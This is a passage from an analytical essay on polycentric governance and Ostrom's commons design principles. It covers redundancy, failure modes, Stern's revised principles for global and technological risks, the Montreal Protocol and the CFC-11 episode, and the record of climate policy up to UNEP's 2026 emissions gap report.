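| Centres have ways to deliberate and learn together | Yes | Yes | |
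| People can hold decision-makers to account | Yes | | |
| There are formal and informal ways to settle disputes | Yes | | |

The conditions in the table are best read as hypotheses, because Carlisle and Gruby drew them from earlier research on natural resources and city government and did not test them as a set. They also leave open which conditions are necessary and which only help, since that probably varies from case to case.

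### Learning from one another's experiments

Ten regions can try ten rules and copy the one that works, whereas a single authority usually tries one at a time. This advantage depends on the regions trying different rules, and Carlisle and Gruby point out that independent centres may all settle on the same policy.

The centres also need results they can see and compare. The 1961 article contrasts smog control with policing. Two cities can sample their air to learn whose smog programme does more, but arrests per 10,000 people are a poor measure of whose police are better, because they also depend on conditions in each city. Where measurement is this poor, a region may copy a neighbour's failure. If the centres share nothing, each has to repeat the others' mistakes. Meetings help, though powerful members can dominate them and steer what the rest learn.

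### Fitting the problem, and who can leave

Local bodies know local conditions, but this knowledge helps only with problems they can control. Pasadena suffered severe smog in the 1950s, and the city was too small an area to control it. Counties set up air pollution districts, but these also proved too small, and the state of California took on a growing role. Vincent Ostrom also describes a city that discharges its sewage just downstream of its own boundary. The people who live there suffer the pollution and may have no vote on the decision. Local autonomy therefore needs shared rules that stop each centre from shifting harm onto others, and room for new bodies to form when no existing body matches the problem.

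Several scholars in the Ostroms' tradition stress that it should be easy to enter, leave and switch between providers. A town that can hire a different contractor, or a family that can move, puts pressure on a bad government without waiting for an election. But easy exit also helps anyone who wants to escape a rule. McGinnis recounts that when some American states tightened their pollution laws, poorer states offered laxer ones to attract industry. This is leakage, the shift of a restricted activity to a place where the restriction does not apply. National regulation then set a minimum standard. Later, as campaigners shamed polluters and customers began to prefer cleaner products, companies started to compete on their environmental records. His account is a short illustration, without figures for what each step contributed, but the order matters because competition became useful after the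 minimum standard was in place.

### Redundancy

In an example that Carlisle and Gruby quote, Elinor Ostrom imagined a row of coastal fisheries in which any new policy has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If a single agency regulates the whole coast, its policy fails everywhere one time in ten. If three independent authorities each regulate a part, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

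Dividing the coast among three authorities leaves the average loss unchanged, because each part still fails one time in ten. But total loss becomes very rare, and there is nearly always a healthy stretch from which fish and good rules can spread. The chance that *at least one* authority fails also rises, from 10% to about 27% (1 − 0.9³). This does little harm if each failure affects only that authority's waters, but if one failure were enough to ruin the entire coast, three authorities would be more dangerous than one.

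The authorities also have to be independent in practice. If all three rely on the same mistaken fish count, they will fail together, and the risk of total loss returns to one in ten. Learning makes this worse in one respect, because regions that copy the best rule also copy any hidden flaw in it.

A backup authority is useful only if someone is held accountable when it fails to act. Maine's lobster fishery has the kind of backup that Ostrom had in mind. Local groups of fishers, known as harbour gangs, control who may fish, while state law protects the breeding stock. State regulators have also stepped in when local failures threatened the fishery. In South Africa's Eastern Cape, the political scientist Evan Lieberman found that infectious disease control was weaker because several authorities had the same duties. Each could leave the work to the others, and citizens could not tell whom to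 blame.

### Trust and disputes

Conditional cooperation depends on trust, and Elinor Ostrom thought small and large governance units could both help sustain it. Small units let people talk face to face, while larger ones can deal with local tyrants and people who refuse to contribute. Trust is harder at a distance, because members of one centre have to believe reports about people they will never meet.

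A polycentric system also has to survive disagreements. A study of the Pearl River basin in China, which the researchers classed as polycentric, found few incentives to cooperate and intense competition for resources, which made the system less effective and less able to adapt. Somebody has to be able to settle such conflicts, but the 1961 article warned that each appeal to a higher government gives that government more control, until the lower centres have little independence left. Carlisle and Gruby therefore recommend a choice of methods, from informal mediation to courts. States usually face the opposite problem, since they may have no higher authority to appeal to.

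### How polycentric systems fail

McGinnis lists six "failures" to which these systems are prone, by analogy with the market failures of economics:

- *Structural inequities*: small, concentrated groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones, and can push costs onto them.
- *Incremental bias*: many bodies can block a change, so only small changes get through.
- *High complexity*: newcomers cannot find their way around, which favours the experts already inside.
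- *Structural fissures*: a network of insiders runs each policy field and shuts out the others.
- *Coordination failures*: working together is itself a collective-action problem, and it gets harder as the scale grows. McGinnis calls this the Achilles' heel of polycentric governance.
- *Lack of normative clarity*: participants pursue different goals, and few citizens will rally to a system whose main justification is economies of scale.

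American health care has several of these problems. Public agencies and private organisations built it piece by piece, each for the group it wanted to serve, which left duplication in some places and gaps in others. Many early supporters of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, hoped it would grow to cover everyone. Instead, the unexpected cost of Medicare and its companion scheme, Medicaid, created strong opposition to any expansion. People with satisfactory coverage also had less reason to risk a wider reform. A partial success can therefore make a complete solution harder to reach, which is a serious drawback when the partial solution leaves a dangerous gap.

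McGinnis thinks that a polycentric system contains remedies for its own failures. If one level is deadlocked, people can appeal to another, and somebody may step in to fill a gap that nobody planned for. In his 2016 talk *Polycentricity in Global Governance*, he applied this idea to climate policy and suggested that the lack of a powerful authority above states reinforces their need to work together. This is the weakest part of his case, because Hardin's herders also needed to work together and still did not. Without a higher authority, there is also little leadership from above, which is one of the remedies he lists.

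Reforming such a system also takes time and patience, by McGinnis's own account, and the American clean-up he admires took decades. The damage in that case built up gradually, and much of it was reversible.

The case for polycentric governance can also become circular. McGinnis recommends looking for the "missing institutions" that keep a system from the ideal. This is sensible advice for a reformer, but if every failure shows that the system was not polycentric enough, no failure can count against the theory. A commentary from UC Davis argues against "reflexively assuming" that polycentric systems are good, and in favor of asking which structures work well in which settings.

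### A checklist

The conditions above reduce to eight yes-or-no questions to ask about a real system. Each "no" removes the reason to expect a particular advantage. A single "no" does not prove that the system will fail, because one strong condition can partly make up for a weak one.

1. Can each centre make decisions that the others cannot simply cancel, and do the centres change what they do in response to one another?
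2. Do some rules bind all of them, including a minimum standard that nobody may go below?
3. Does the centres' combined authority cover the whole problem, including harm that crosses borders?
4. Do they measure the same things and let others see the results?
5. Can new bodies form, and can people leave bad ones, without letting those whom the rules restrain escape?
6. Can the people affected tell who is responsible, and do something about it?
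7. Can somebody settle disputes in a way that the parties will accept?
8. If one centre fails, does the damage stay small enough for the others to contain and repair?

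## Extending the principles to global resources and technological risks

A country that burns coal is much like a herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture, because it keeps the electricity and shares the damage with everyone else. Two years after *Governing the Commons*, McGinnis and Ostrom (1992) argued in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* that research on villages is relevant to cooperation between states. They reasoned that many local and global problems are alike in substance, and that the underlying logic is also alike, so the principles behind successful cooperation should be similar. They added that a global regime that undermines the conditions for local cooperation is unlikely to last.

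### The case for transfer

Some global resources can be depleted in the same way as local ones. Ten countries can fish out a sea just as ten villages can fish out a bay. The similarity in incentives is broader, because governments, like the herders in the simple model, can each gain from an action while sharing the harm with others. But governments may not be able to solve the problem as villagers did, by watching one another, talking and punishing, and the simple model doesn't show whether they can. The step from similar incentives to shared principles is therefore the weakest in the argument, and only evidence can support it.

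Good evidence from Nepal supports the claim about undermining local cooperation. Ostrom and colleagues describe how the government replaced five farmer-built irrigation systems with Chiregad, a single system with modern engineering works. Its designers did not study the farmers' rules, and it never supplied water consistently to more than two of the villages the old systems had served. In a comparison of 97 farmer-owned and 21 government-owned systems, farmers at the far end of the canals grew 2.4 full crops a year under their own management and 1.8 under the government's. These results are a warning for anyone designing global rules, but they give no reason to expect states to cooperate in the first place.

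Local and global resources are also alike in that both can lack an effective outside enforcer. Paul Stern (2011) of the US National Research Council observes in *Design principles for global commons* that a world government is infeasible, so scholars of international agreements have had to study self-government. Many villagers had no effective enforcer above them either, because some national governments claim final control over a resource but neither monitor it nor enforce their own regulations. If villagers can cooperate when their government does not enforce rules, the lack of a world government does not rule out cooperation between states.

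The likeness is only partial, though. A government can override the villagers' rules or back them, and no authority above states can do either.

### Difficulties at global scale

In the same 1999 review, Ostrom and colleagues listed six reasons why global commons would be harder to govern:

- *Scale*: more participants make it harder to organise, agree on rules and enforce them.
- *Cultural diversity*: people have more ways of organising to learn from, but less chance of finding shared interests. Economic differences between rich and poor countries make this worse.
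- *Linked resources*: biodiversity and the climate affect each other in more complicated ways than a forest and a pasture do.
- *Faster change*: past lessons go out of date before people can apply them.
- *Unanimity*: a treaty needs each government's consent, so a government can demand favours for joining.
- *One planet*: people cannot try a policy on one globe and move to another if it fails.

Scale may matter less than it seems. Fewer than 200 governments negotiate treaties, a smaller group than the irrigators of Castellón, although each government must also get millions of people to comply. Having only one planet is a more serious problem. Separate fisheries with their own rules are unlikely to fail together, but there is only one atmosphere, so the risk cannot be spread in this way. Ostrom and colleagues concluded that the new challenges "clearly erode the confidence" with which anyone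 can build on local successes, which they called only "starting points".

*The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) responds to such difficulties by asking what a governing system must do when conditions are unfavourable. It accepts that governance is easier where monitoring is cheap, change is moderate, people meet often, outsiders are easy to exclude and users support enforcement, and that few places have all of these conditions. Where they are missing, it argues, a governing system has to supply trustworthy information, deal with conflict, get people to comply, provide infrastructure and prepare for change. Infrastructure includes technology, which can affect the choice of institutions. Private grazing rights were expensive to enforce until barbed wire made fencing cheap.

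For large-scale problems they recommended three strategies. One is *analytic deliberation*, in which scientists, users and the interested public discuss the evidence in a structured way. On the Mississippi, government agencies, landowners, environmental groups and academics helped build a computer model of the river and tested it against historical data. Most came to trust the model, and they reached consensus on how to manage the river.

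*Nesting*, the eighth design principle, here includes layers that look redundant. Canada's northern cod fishery shows the danger of relying on one layer. Government scientists treated the cod as a single stock and relied on offshore catches to estimate its size. Inshore fishers were landing ever-smaller fish and doubted the estimates, but the government set generous quotas, and the fishery collapsed.

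*Institutional variety* combines government rules, markets and self-government, because someone who can evade one kind of rule may find it harder to evade several. New Zealand, for instance, lets fishers trade catch permits and has added bodies through which they help manage the fishery.

These examples support the strategies, but all three come from within a single country, where a government could impose a decision if the talks failed. Dietz and colleagues also cited treaties that protected the ozone layer and the Rhine, but acknowledged that efforts on greenhouse gases had not yet had an effect. They were "guardedly optimistic" and described the principles as less well tested at regional and global scales.

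### Stern's comparison

Stern's 2011 paper is the fullest attempt to revise the principles. It covers global resources and what he calls risk commons, or shared exposure to the hazards of a technology. He begins with six features of the local cases Ostrom studied and asks what happens to each at global scale.

| | Local commons | Global commons |
|---|---|---|
| **Area** | A forest or watershed | The planet |
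| **Users** | Tens to thousands | Millions to billions |
| **Awareness** | People use the resource deliberately and depend on it for much of their living | Damage is an unintended by-product that people easily overlook |
| **Interests** | Gains and losses fall mainly on the users | Many losses fall on other places and later generations |
| **Culture and institutions** | Largely shared | Varied |
| **Learning** | The resource renews within a generation and behaves predictably | Renewal is slow, the science is hard and the system itself is changing |

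The difference in interests weakens the case for transfer the most. Suppose three-quarters of the harm from an extra cow falls on people outside the group of ten herders. The cow still brings its owner 10 and does 20 of damage, but the herders now bear only 5 of it. As a group they gain 5, while outsiders lose 15. Even a well-run herders' association, with honest guards and a fair court, would allow the cow, because self-government protects a resource only when the people who govern it also suffer most of the damage.

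Stern sees this pattern in climate change, where many of the people who stand to lose most live on other continents or have not yet been born. The largest users have strong reasons to carry on as before, and some can move their business elsewhere when the damage reaches them. Learning from mistakes is also much harder because carbon dioxide affects the climate for at least a thousand years after its release.

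### The revised list

Stern judged that most of the principles still apply, and he added four.

| Principle | Does it apply? | Stern's revision, or the main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | No | National borders can only mark where each government enforces an agreement. |
| Fit | Possibly | Nobody can specify all the planet's ecological conditions. |
| Participation | Yes | Give the full range of interested and affected parties a meaningful part in making rules. |
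| Accountable monitoring | Yes | Keep monitors independent of the users and answerable to everyone affected. |
| Graduated sanctions | Yes | Authority to punish is limited when the parties are far apart. |
| Conflict resolution | Yes | The parties have different legal systems and may live in different centuries. |
| Right to organise | Yes | Higher authorities should delegate power and also supply knowledge and other resources. |
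| Nested enterprises | Yes | Lower levels need help, and must not push their costs onto others. |
| Investment in science | Added | Results are uncertain, and people read them to suit their interests. |
| Science joined to public deliberation | Added | Somebody must decide when and how scientists and affected people should meet. |
| Planned adaptation | Added | Institutions need a way to build new findings into their rules. |
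| Variety of institutions | Added | The types have to work well in combination. |

Ostrom's principle that rules should fit local conditions can still apply at a global scale where a rule can reflect one important fact about the planet. For example, the effects of carbon dioxide are practically irreversible, so a limit on total emissions over about 40 years fits the problem better than a target for a single future year, which leaves earlier emissions uncounted.

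Monitoring changes more when the principles are extended to global resources. Farmers in Valencia's irrigation systems watched their neighbours' gates to protect their own water. A large polluter is in the best position to measure its pollution but has a reason to under-report it, so somebody else has to check. The monitors also need to agree on whom to watch, because ranking countries by the fuel they burn gives a very different order from ranking them by the fuel burned to make the goods they consume.

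The change to the right to organise is the most radical. Stern warns that letting local users write their own rules can be counterproductive when they can shift harms onto others, so higher authorities may have to restrict that right in some matters and support it in others. This brings back a need for outside authority that the original principles had reduced, and often no such authority exists between states.

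The evidence behind the revised list is also weaker. Stern acknowledges that global commons, unlike local ones, do not offer many successes to learn from, so he infers his list from local evidence and research on related problems. A "yes" in his table means that a principle is worth pursuing, but the difficulties he lists beside it are often severe.

### Institutions outside government

Most proposals for global problems rely on treaties, national regulation or changes in prices. The paper's practical aim is to add non-governmental institutions that work by self-government. Stern's main example is a company's reputation, which is an asset if customers and investors care how the company behaves. The company may accept costly environmental standards to protect that reputation, so an organisation that publicises good and bad conduct around the world can influence a multinational without any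 power to regulate it.

Stern's earlier research gave him another reason to look beyond governments. Some studies had found that American energy-saving programmes were more successful when a community group or a city-owned utility ran them than when a larger, more distant organisation ran similar ones.

Reputational pressure has little effect on those with no public reputation to lose, such as a secret military laboratory or a firm whose customers never learn what it does, and a scandal usually comes after the harm. Dietz and colleagues found that voluntary schemes seemed to succeed when firms that joined early gained something and when other measures also pushed firms to comply. Non-governmental institutions are therefore a useful addition to binding rules, but the evidence does not support using them as a replacement.

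### The list applied to nanomaterials

Stern had already begun to apply this thinking to new technologies in *Generic Lessons Learned About Societal Responses to Emerging Technologies* (Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues, 2009), which adapted the requirements for governing shared resources to technologies such as nanotechnology and genetic engineering. Nanotechnology produces materials with structures so small that a familiar substance can behave very differently. Roco (2005), of the US National Science Foundation, had warned that innovation in the field was outpacing regulation.

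Suppose a company sells packaging with a new nanoparticle coating, and nobody yet knows whether the particles harm factory workers or river life. Inspectors can list the factories, but they cannot draw a boundary around the people exposed, because the packaging crosses borders and the particles wash downstream. Under the principle of fit, the existing rules have a clear fault. Some American laws exempted substances made in amounts below a set weight, which makes little sense when the danger comes from a particle's size and behaviour. A rule that fits would apply to any particle with the relevant properties, however little of it the company makes.

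Participation would bring in workers and people downstream, who may know things that experts do not. After the Chernobyl accident, scientists told sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, to keep their flocks off contaminated grass in the valleys. The farmers knew this was impractical because the pastures had no fences.

Independent laboratories would test the packaging's coating because the company, though it knows the most about the coating, profits from good results. The company might face a small fine for a late report and a ban on sales for hiding test results. A panel agreed on by both sides could settle a dispute between the company and a country that refuses the packaging. National regulators would set limits within international testing standards, and richer countries could share their methods with countries that lack suitable laboratories.

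Stern's additions deal with what nobody knows at the start. Public money would pay for research on toxicity, and regulators would meet scientists, companies and affected people at each stage from research to sale, as Stern and colleagues recommend. The regulators would revise the limits as results came in. Insurers and large buyers could refuse untested coatings even where the law allowed them.

Applied this way, the list gives a sensible programme for a hazard that grows with each product sold. Its main weakness is that nothing on it compels a country outside the arrangement to regulate a company that moves there. Stern and colleagues point out that developers can sometimes escape regulation by crossing a border.

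### A shared risk and a shared stock

Research on common-pool resources deals mostly with things people take out of the environment, such as fish and timber, whereas technological hazards usually come from things people put into the world. Stern and colleagues thought this difference might require changes to the theory.

If ten laboratories study a dangerous virus, and each has an independent 0.1% chance a year of causing a global outbreak, the chance that at least one does so is about 1% a year. In this respect the risk resembles a shared pasture, because each additional laboratory uses up a little more of the risk that the world is willing to accept.

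Now suppose that one of the ten laboratories is careless and its risk is 5%. The combined risk rises to nearly 6%, and closing the nine careful laboratories would lower it only to 5%. Restraint by the careful majority therefore does little to reduce the risk from the virus, whereas restraint by most herders still saves most of the grass, because one herder's animals can eat only so much.

A pasture also thins before it fails, which gives the herders time to react, but the laboratories may give no warning before an outbreak. If all ten laboratories are careful, the chance of ten years without an outbreak is about 90%. If one is careless, the chance is still about 55%. Ten years without an outbreak is therefore only weak evidence that the rules are working.

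The two cases also differ in subtractability. One person's exposure to an outbreak does not leave less exposure for others, so a shared risk is not a common-pool resource in the strict sense. David Rozas and colleagues met a related problem when they applied Stern's comparison to Wikipedia and free software in a 2021 article, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons*. They kept his points about conflicting interests and cultural differences but set aside those about degradation and learning, because use does not wear out a digital resource and online communities learn readily from experience. A technological risk likewise has no stock to wear out, but learning from experience is harder because that experience may be the disaster itself.

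Several principles therefore need to be adapted. Monitors have to watch conduct, including safety procedures and near misses, because the absence of an accident is poor evidence of safety. Graduated sanctions suit a skipped inspection or a late report, but no penalty can undo a global outbreak. It also becomes more important for the people exposed to the risk to participate in making the rules, because they cannot leave and may gain nothing from the research.

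Boundaries are more useful than Stern's "no" implies. Governments can sometimes limit who has access to dangerous materials or skills, even though no one can draw a boundary around the people at risk. Treaties against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons try to do this by restricting access to knowledge and equipment. Such limits are useful only while the materials or skills remain scarce.

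Hazards also differ in how many people it takes to cause or prevent them. *Global risk the wildfire in the commons* (2015), an essay in the journal Angle, contrasts risks such as climate change, which almost everyone must act together to reduce, with "wildfire" risks, in which one person or group is enough to make everyone suffer. Pollution from nanomaterials is closer to climate change, because it builds up product by product and may leave time to tighten a rule. An engineered virus is closer to a wildfire, so the revised principles can help only if they prevent the first release.

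## The record at global scale in ozone and climate policy

Stern found few successful global regimes to learn from. The best known is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Efforts to limit climate change also concern the atmosphere but have achieved much less, so comparing the two is a rough test of which parts of Ostrom's work hold between countries.

Ozone in the upper atmosphere shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. *Governing the invisible commons* (Epstein, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) classifies ozone protection as a public good but still applies research on common-pool resources to it, because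 a company that makes CFCs keeps the profit while the whole world shares the damage.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. At first it required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. In 1990 and 1992, governments strengthened this to an almost complete phase-out by 1996, with developing countries given until 2010. Negotiators could compare gases by a single number, ozone-depletion potential, so they banned the most damaging ones first and allowed less damaging ones as temporary replacements.

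Once a gas is on the list, member countries can speed up its phase-out by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries, and the new date binds every member. This partly solves the problem of unanimity, since one government cannot demand favours for agreeing to a faster timetable. Adding a new gas still takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

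Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade CFCs with countries outside it. This rule kept manufacturers from moving to a non-member country and continuing to supply the world. It also cut non-members off from suppliers and customers, and they lost more of both as membership grew. By September 2009 every country had joined.

Poor countries had done little of the damage to the ozone layer and faced high costs for alternatives to the chemicals that caused it. Rich countries therefore pay into the Multilateral Fund, which covers poor countries' extra cost of switching and helps them with technology. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee.

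Expert panels assess the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss and the available substitutes for the chemicals that damage it. The panel on substitutes includes industry engineers, who know what is feasible in manufacturing. Governments have repeatedly tightened the rules in response to such findings, so the treaty is a working example of the planned adaptation that Stern recommended.

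If one government doubts that another is complying, it can write with evidence to the treaty's secretariat, which is hosted by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP's *Annex II* (1998) requires the secretariat to send a copy to the accused government within two weeks. The possible responses in UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* range from technical and financial help, through cautions, to the suspension of rights under the treaty.

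### The principles that the ozone treaty meets

Epstein and colleagues compared the years before the treaty took effect with the period from 1989 to 2012. The table gives their judgement of the later period for all entries except conflict resolution and the right to organise. Those two come from a companion study by Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014), in *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*.

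| Principle | Met? | In the ozone case |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | No | The gases spread through the whole atmosphere. |
| Fit | Yes | Global rules match global damage, and the Fund and later deadlines share the costs fairly. |
| Participation | Yes | Developing countries and large producers helped to shape the rules. |
| Accountable monitoring | Partly | An independent secretariat compiles national data, but it does not answer to the producers. |
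| Graduated sanctions | No | Penalties exist on paper, but members had never used them. |
| Conflict resolution | Partly | Negotiation between governments takes the place of a court. |
| Right to organise | No | Producers cannot write their own rules, though the chemical company DuPont influenced the negotiations. |
| Nested enterprises | Yes | Countries formed groups with similar interests, and the Fund's committee made this formal. |

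Compliance was high even though nobody had used the penalties, and Epstein and colleagues suggest that graduated sanctions may matter less between nations. This case alone doesn't establish that, because penalties can go unused when the threat of them is enough, and the trade ban made it costly to be outside the treaty from the start. We cannot tell from the record which countries complied willingly and which complied because they feared losing trade.

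The treaty is also far more uniform than the systems Ostrom studied. The irrigators of Valencia and Alicante, a short distance apart, wrote very different rules. The Protocol has essentially two timetables, one for rich countries and one for poor ones, which Epstein and colleagues call "two-sizes-fits-all". They conclude that a centralised regime solved a global problem that had few major producers.

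### The missing CFC-11

Governments report their own production to the secretariat, so a government that overlooks an illegal factory will also report wrong figures. Atmospheric scientists provide a separate check by measuring the gases in the air.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that one of these gases, CFC-11, was disappearing about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam manufacturers in China had admitted to its investigators that they were using the gas.

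In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the increase.

This is the best evidence from any global case for distinguishing, as Cox and colleagues did, between monitoring the users and monitoring the resource. Users' official figures were wrong, and air measurements exposed the error. American, European and Asian scientists, a campaign group and the Chinese government all contributed to the result, though none had authority over the others. Members never suspended China's rights under the treaty, so evidence and publicity were enough once a capable government decided to act.

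However, about five years passed between the start of the increase and the first report, and the stations could not locate the rest of the emissions. The delay did limited harm because ozone loss builds up gradually.

### Five large systems compared

Fleischman and colleagues looked for the principles in five large systems, of which the ozone treaty was one.

| System | Outcome | What helped or hurt |
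|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Partial improvement | Good monitoring and a fair division of costs |
| River Rhine | Partial improvement | Factories faced penalties and cut their pollution; farms faced none and did less |
| Great Barrier Reef, Australia | Partial improvement | No-fishing zones grew from 4% to 34% of the marine park |
| Indonesian forests | Continued decline | The central government took most of the timber tax, so local governments preferred plantations |
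| Atlantic bluefin tuna | Continued decline | Governments lobbied for their own fleets and disputed the science |

All three of the more successful systems had strong monitoring of the resource, clear rules about who could use it, and limits that suited it. Both failures had weak monitoring. But the principles about self-government had little support. Whether monitors answered to the users did not seem to matter in any of the five systems, and the users' right to organise mattered in only one. Most people affected by the rules for the Rhine and the reef had no direct part in making them. Scientists, campaign groups and elected governments filled some of the roles that users fill in a village.

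Fleischman and colleagues present their results as a direct contradiction of Araral's view that the principles do not work at large scale, but the results fit his view better than this suggests. Any competent ministry would want to know who is using a resource and how much is left. Ostrom's distinctive finding was that users can write the rules and police one another, and the large systems offer the least support for that finding.

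Their finding on sanctions is also uncertain. The conclusion lists graduated sanctions among the well-supported principles, but the detailed results show no clear evidence that grading the penalties affected any outcome. The Rhine case does suggest that some penalty is better than none. The researchers studied five cases, which they chose partly because they knew them well, so all of these results are hypotheses for larger studies to test.

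### Ostrom's case for acting before a treaty

At Copenhagen in December 2009, governments failed to agree on binding cuts in greenhouse gases. The following year Ostrom argued against waiting for them to try again. She called a treaty a "vital, but missing step". But an enforceable agreement would take a long time, and in her view doing nothing until then "maximizes the risk involved for everyone".

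Ostrom's answer to free riding was that cutting emissions often pays for itself locally. Suppose a city spends 10 on cleaner buses, and the climate benefit to the world is 20, shared equally among a thousand cities. The city's share is only 0.02, so it loses 9.98 if only the climate benefit counts. If the buses also save the city 6 in fuel and 5 in hospital bills, it comes out 1.02 ahead without any treaty. Households that insulate their homes and firms that waste less electricity are in the same position.

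The argument also depends on how the harm builds up. In *A Multi-Scale Approach to Coping with Climate Change and Other Collective Action Problems* (2010), Ostrom argues that the harm from climate change does not stay small until emissions pass a threshold. Each tonne of emissions that a city avoids therefore reduces the damage a little, whatever other cities do. Cities can also learn from one another's failed schemes.

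The evidence she cited was of mixed quality:

- *Pledges.* The mayors of 1,026 American cities had promised to cut emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels. Ten states in the north-east had begun auctioning permits to power stations and planned a 10% cut by 2018, and California aimed for 25% by 2020.
- *Cities.* After London began charging drivers to enter its centre, carbon dioxide reportedly fell by 20% in three years. Ostrom took that figure from a Wikipedia article.
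- *Households.* Students at Oberlin College in Ohio used 32% less electricity during a campaign of feedback and prizes. In Sacramento, a utility sent 35,000 randomly chosen customers a comparison with their neighbours, and after six months they had cut their use by 2% more than other customers.
- *Europe.* An emissions trading scheme covered about 12,000 industrial plants, and carbon dioxide emissions in the participating countries were 2% lower in 2005 than in 1990.

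The Sacramento trial is the most rigorous of these and has the smallest effect. The European figure cannot show what the trading scheme achieved, because the scheme only opened in 2005. Ostrom acknowledged that none of this had yet greatly reduced global emissions, and in 2010 the claim that small efforts would add up was mostly a prediction.

### Five problems that Ostrom admitted

Critics had objected that so many separate schemes would undermine one another, and Ostrom set out the five problems that they raised most often.

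**Leakage** has two forms. In the first, the activity moves. If a carbon price closes a steel mill that emits 100 tonnes and a mill elsewhere expands and emits 70 more, global emissions fall by only 30 tonnes, although the region with the carbon price reports a cut of 100. The second happens through market prices. Protecting one forest makes timber more expensive, which gives landowners elsewhere a reason to cut down their own forests.

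Inconsistent policies discourage invention. A company may not develop a cleaner boiler if every region sets a different standard and no single market is large enough to repay the cost.

**Poor certification** can be a problem in schemes that pay for verified emission cuts. A review of 93 projects under the Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries buy credits for cuts in poorer ones, found that most of the consultants who approved the projects lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked and spent only a few hours on each case.

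**Gaming** is clearest with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make a common refrigerant. The same mechanism gave factories credits for destroying the gas. These credits made up almost 30% of the market, and a factory could earn nearly twice as much from them as from the refrigerant. Ostrom reported that some firms appeared to be producing the gas mainly to be paid for destroying it. The credits therefore rewarded factories for making a refrigerant that the ozone treaty listed for phase-out. The European Union stopped accepting them in 2013.

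Free riding remains wherever local benefits are too small. Ostrom noted that many governments and companies were increasing their emissions substantially and had no plans to reduce them.

A treaty would not remove all of these problems. The worst cases of certification and gaming come from the Clean Development Mechanism, which governments created under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. But a treaty that every major emitter joined and obeyed would greatly reduce leakage and free riding. Ostrom replied that people would try to free ride under a treaty too. This is true, but the ozone treaty made free riding expensive, and a network of willing cities has no way to do that.

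### What has happened since 2010

Some of the schemes Ostrom cited reduced emissions. California's emissions fell below its 2020 target in 2016. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the European trading scheme had prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of total emissions. Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff found leakage around the north-eastern US states' scheme, with coal plants inside it running less and gas plants in neighbouring states running more. Total emissions still fell because gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal.

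The combined contribution of all cities, regions and companies is harder to measure because their targets overlap with national ones. Takeshi Kuramochi and colleagues calculated in 2020 that if cities, regions and companies in ten large economies met all their commitments, annual emissions in 2030 would be 1.2 to 2.0 billion tonnes lower than under national policies alone. That reduction would be worthwhile, but the estimate assumes complete success, and the amount is small compared with the world total of nearly 60 billion tonnes.

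In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each country sets its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. The agreement's record is therefore a fair test of a loosely coordinated system with a shared goal.

UNEP compares these pledges with the cuts needed in its annual Emissions Gap Report. The 2026 edition, published in October, concludes that the world can no longer avoid overshooting 1.5°C. Its main figures, as given in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), are:

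| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut needed to keep the overshoot as small as possible | 18% | 45% |
| Cut if countries fully carry out their latest pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Both rows are relative to 2025, so the pledges for 2035 amount to a third of the necessary cut at best. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and the pledges to 2.6°C. Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts all greenhouse gases together. Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) puts the fall from 2024 at 0.16 billion tonnes, too little to show that emissions have peaked. Part of the fall came from fewer wildfires, while emissions from fossil fuels rose.

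The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined three months later and left again in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had estimated that the second withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the expected progress. According to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, because of growing electricity demand and a revival of coal power. That increase nearly equals the estimated net fall in global emissions. The withdrawal also made the gap between pledges and policies look narrower, because UNEP removed the American pledge from its total.

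Climate policy has still made progress. UNEP's 2024 report projected 3.1°C of warming under current policies, and its 2025 report projected 2.8°C, though changes in method account for some of the difference. The agency's summary of the 2026 report, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), says that solar and wind power have grown faster since the Paris Agreement than even the most optimistic forecasts, and that climate policies have measurably reduced emissions.

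Solar power is the strongest example in Ostrom's favour. Germany paid generous prices for solar electricity before it was competitive, Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found that the cost of solar energy fell by 85% between 2010 and 2019. Neither country needed a treaty that forced others to follow, and every country can now buy cheap panels. The effect was much larger than the sum of each city's savings would suggest.

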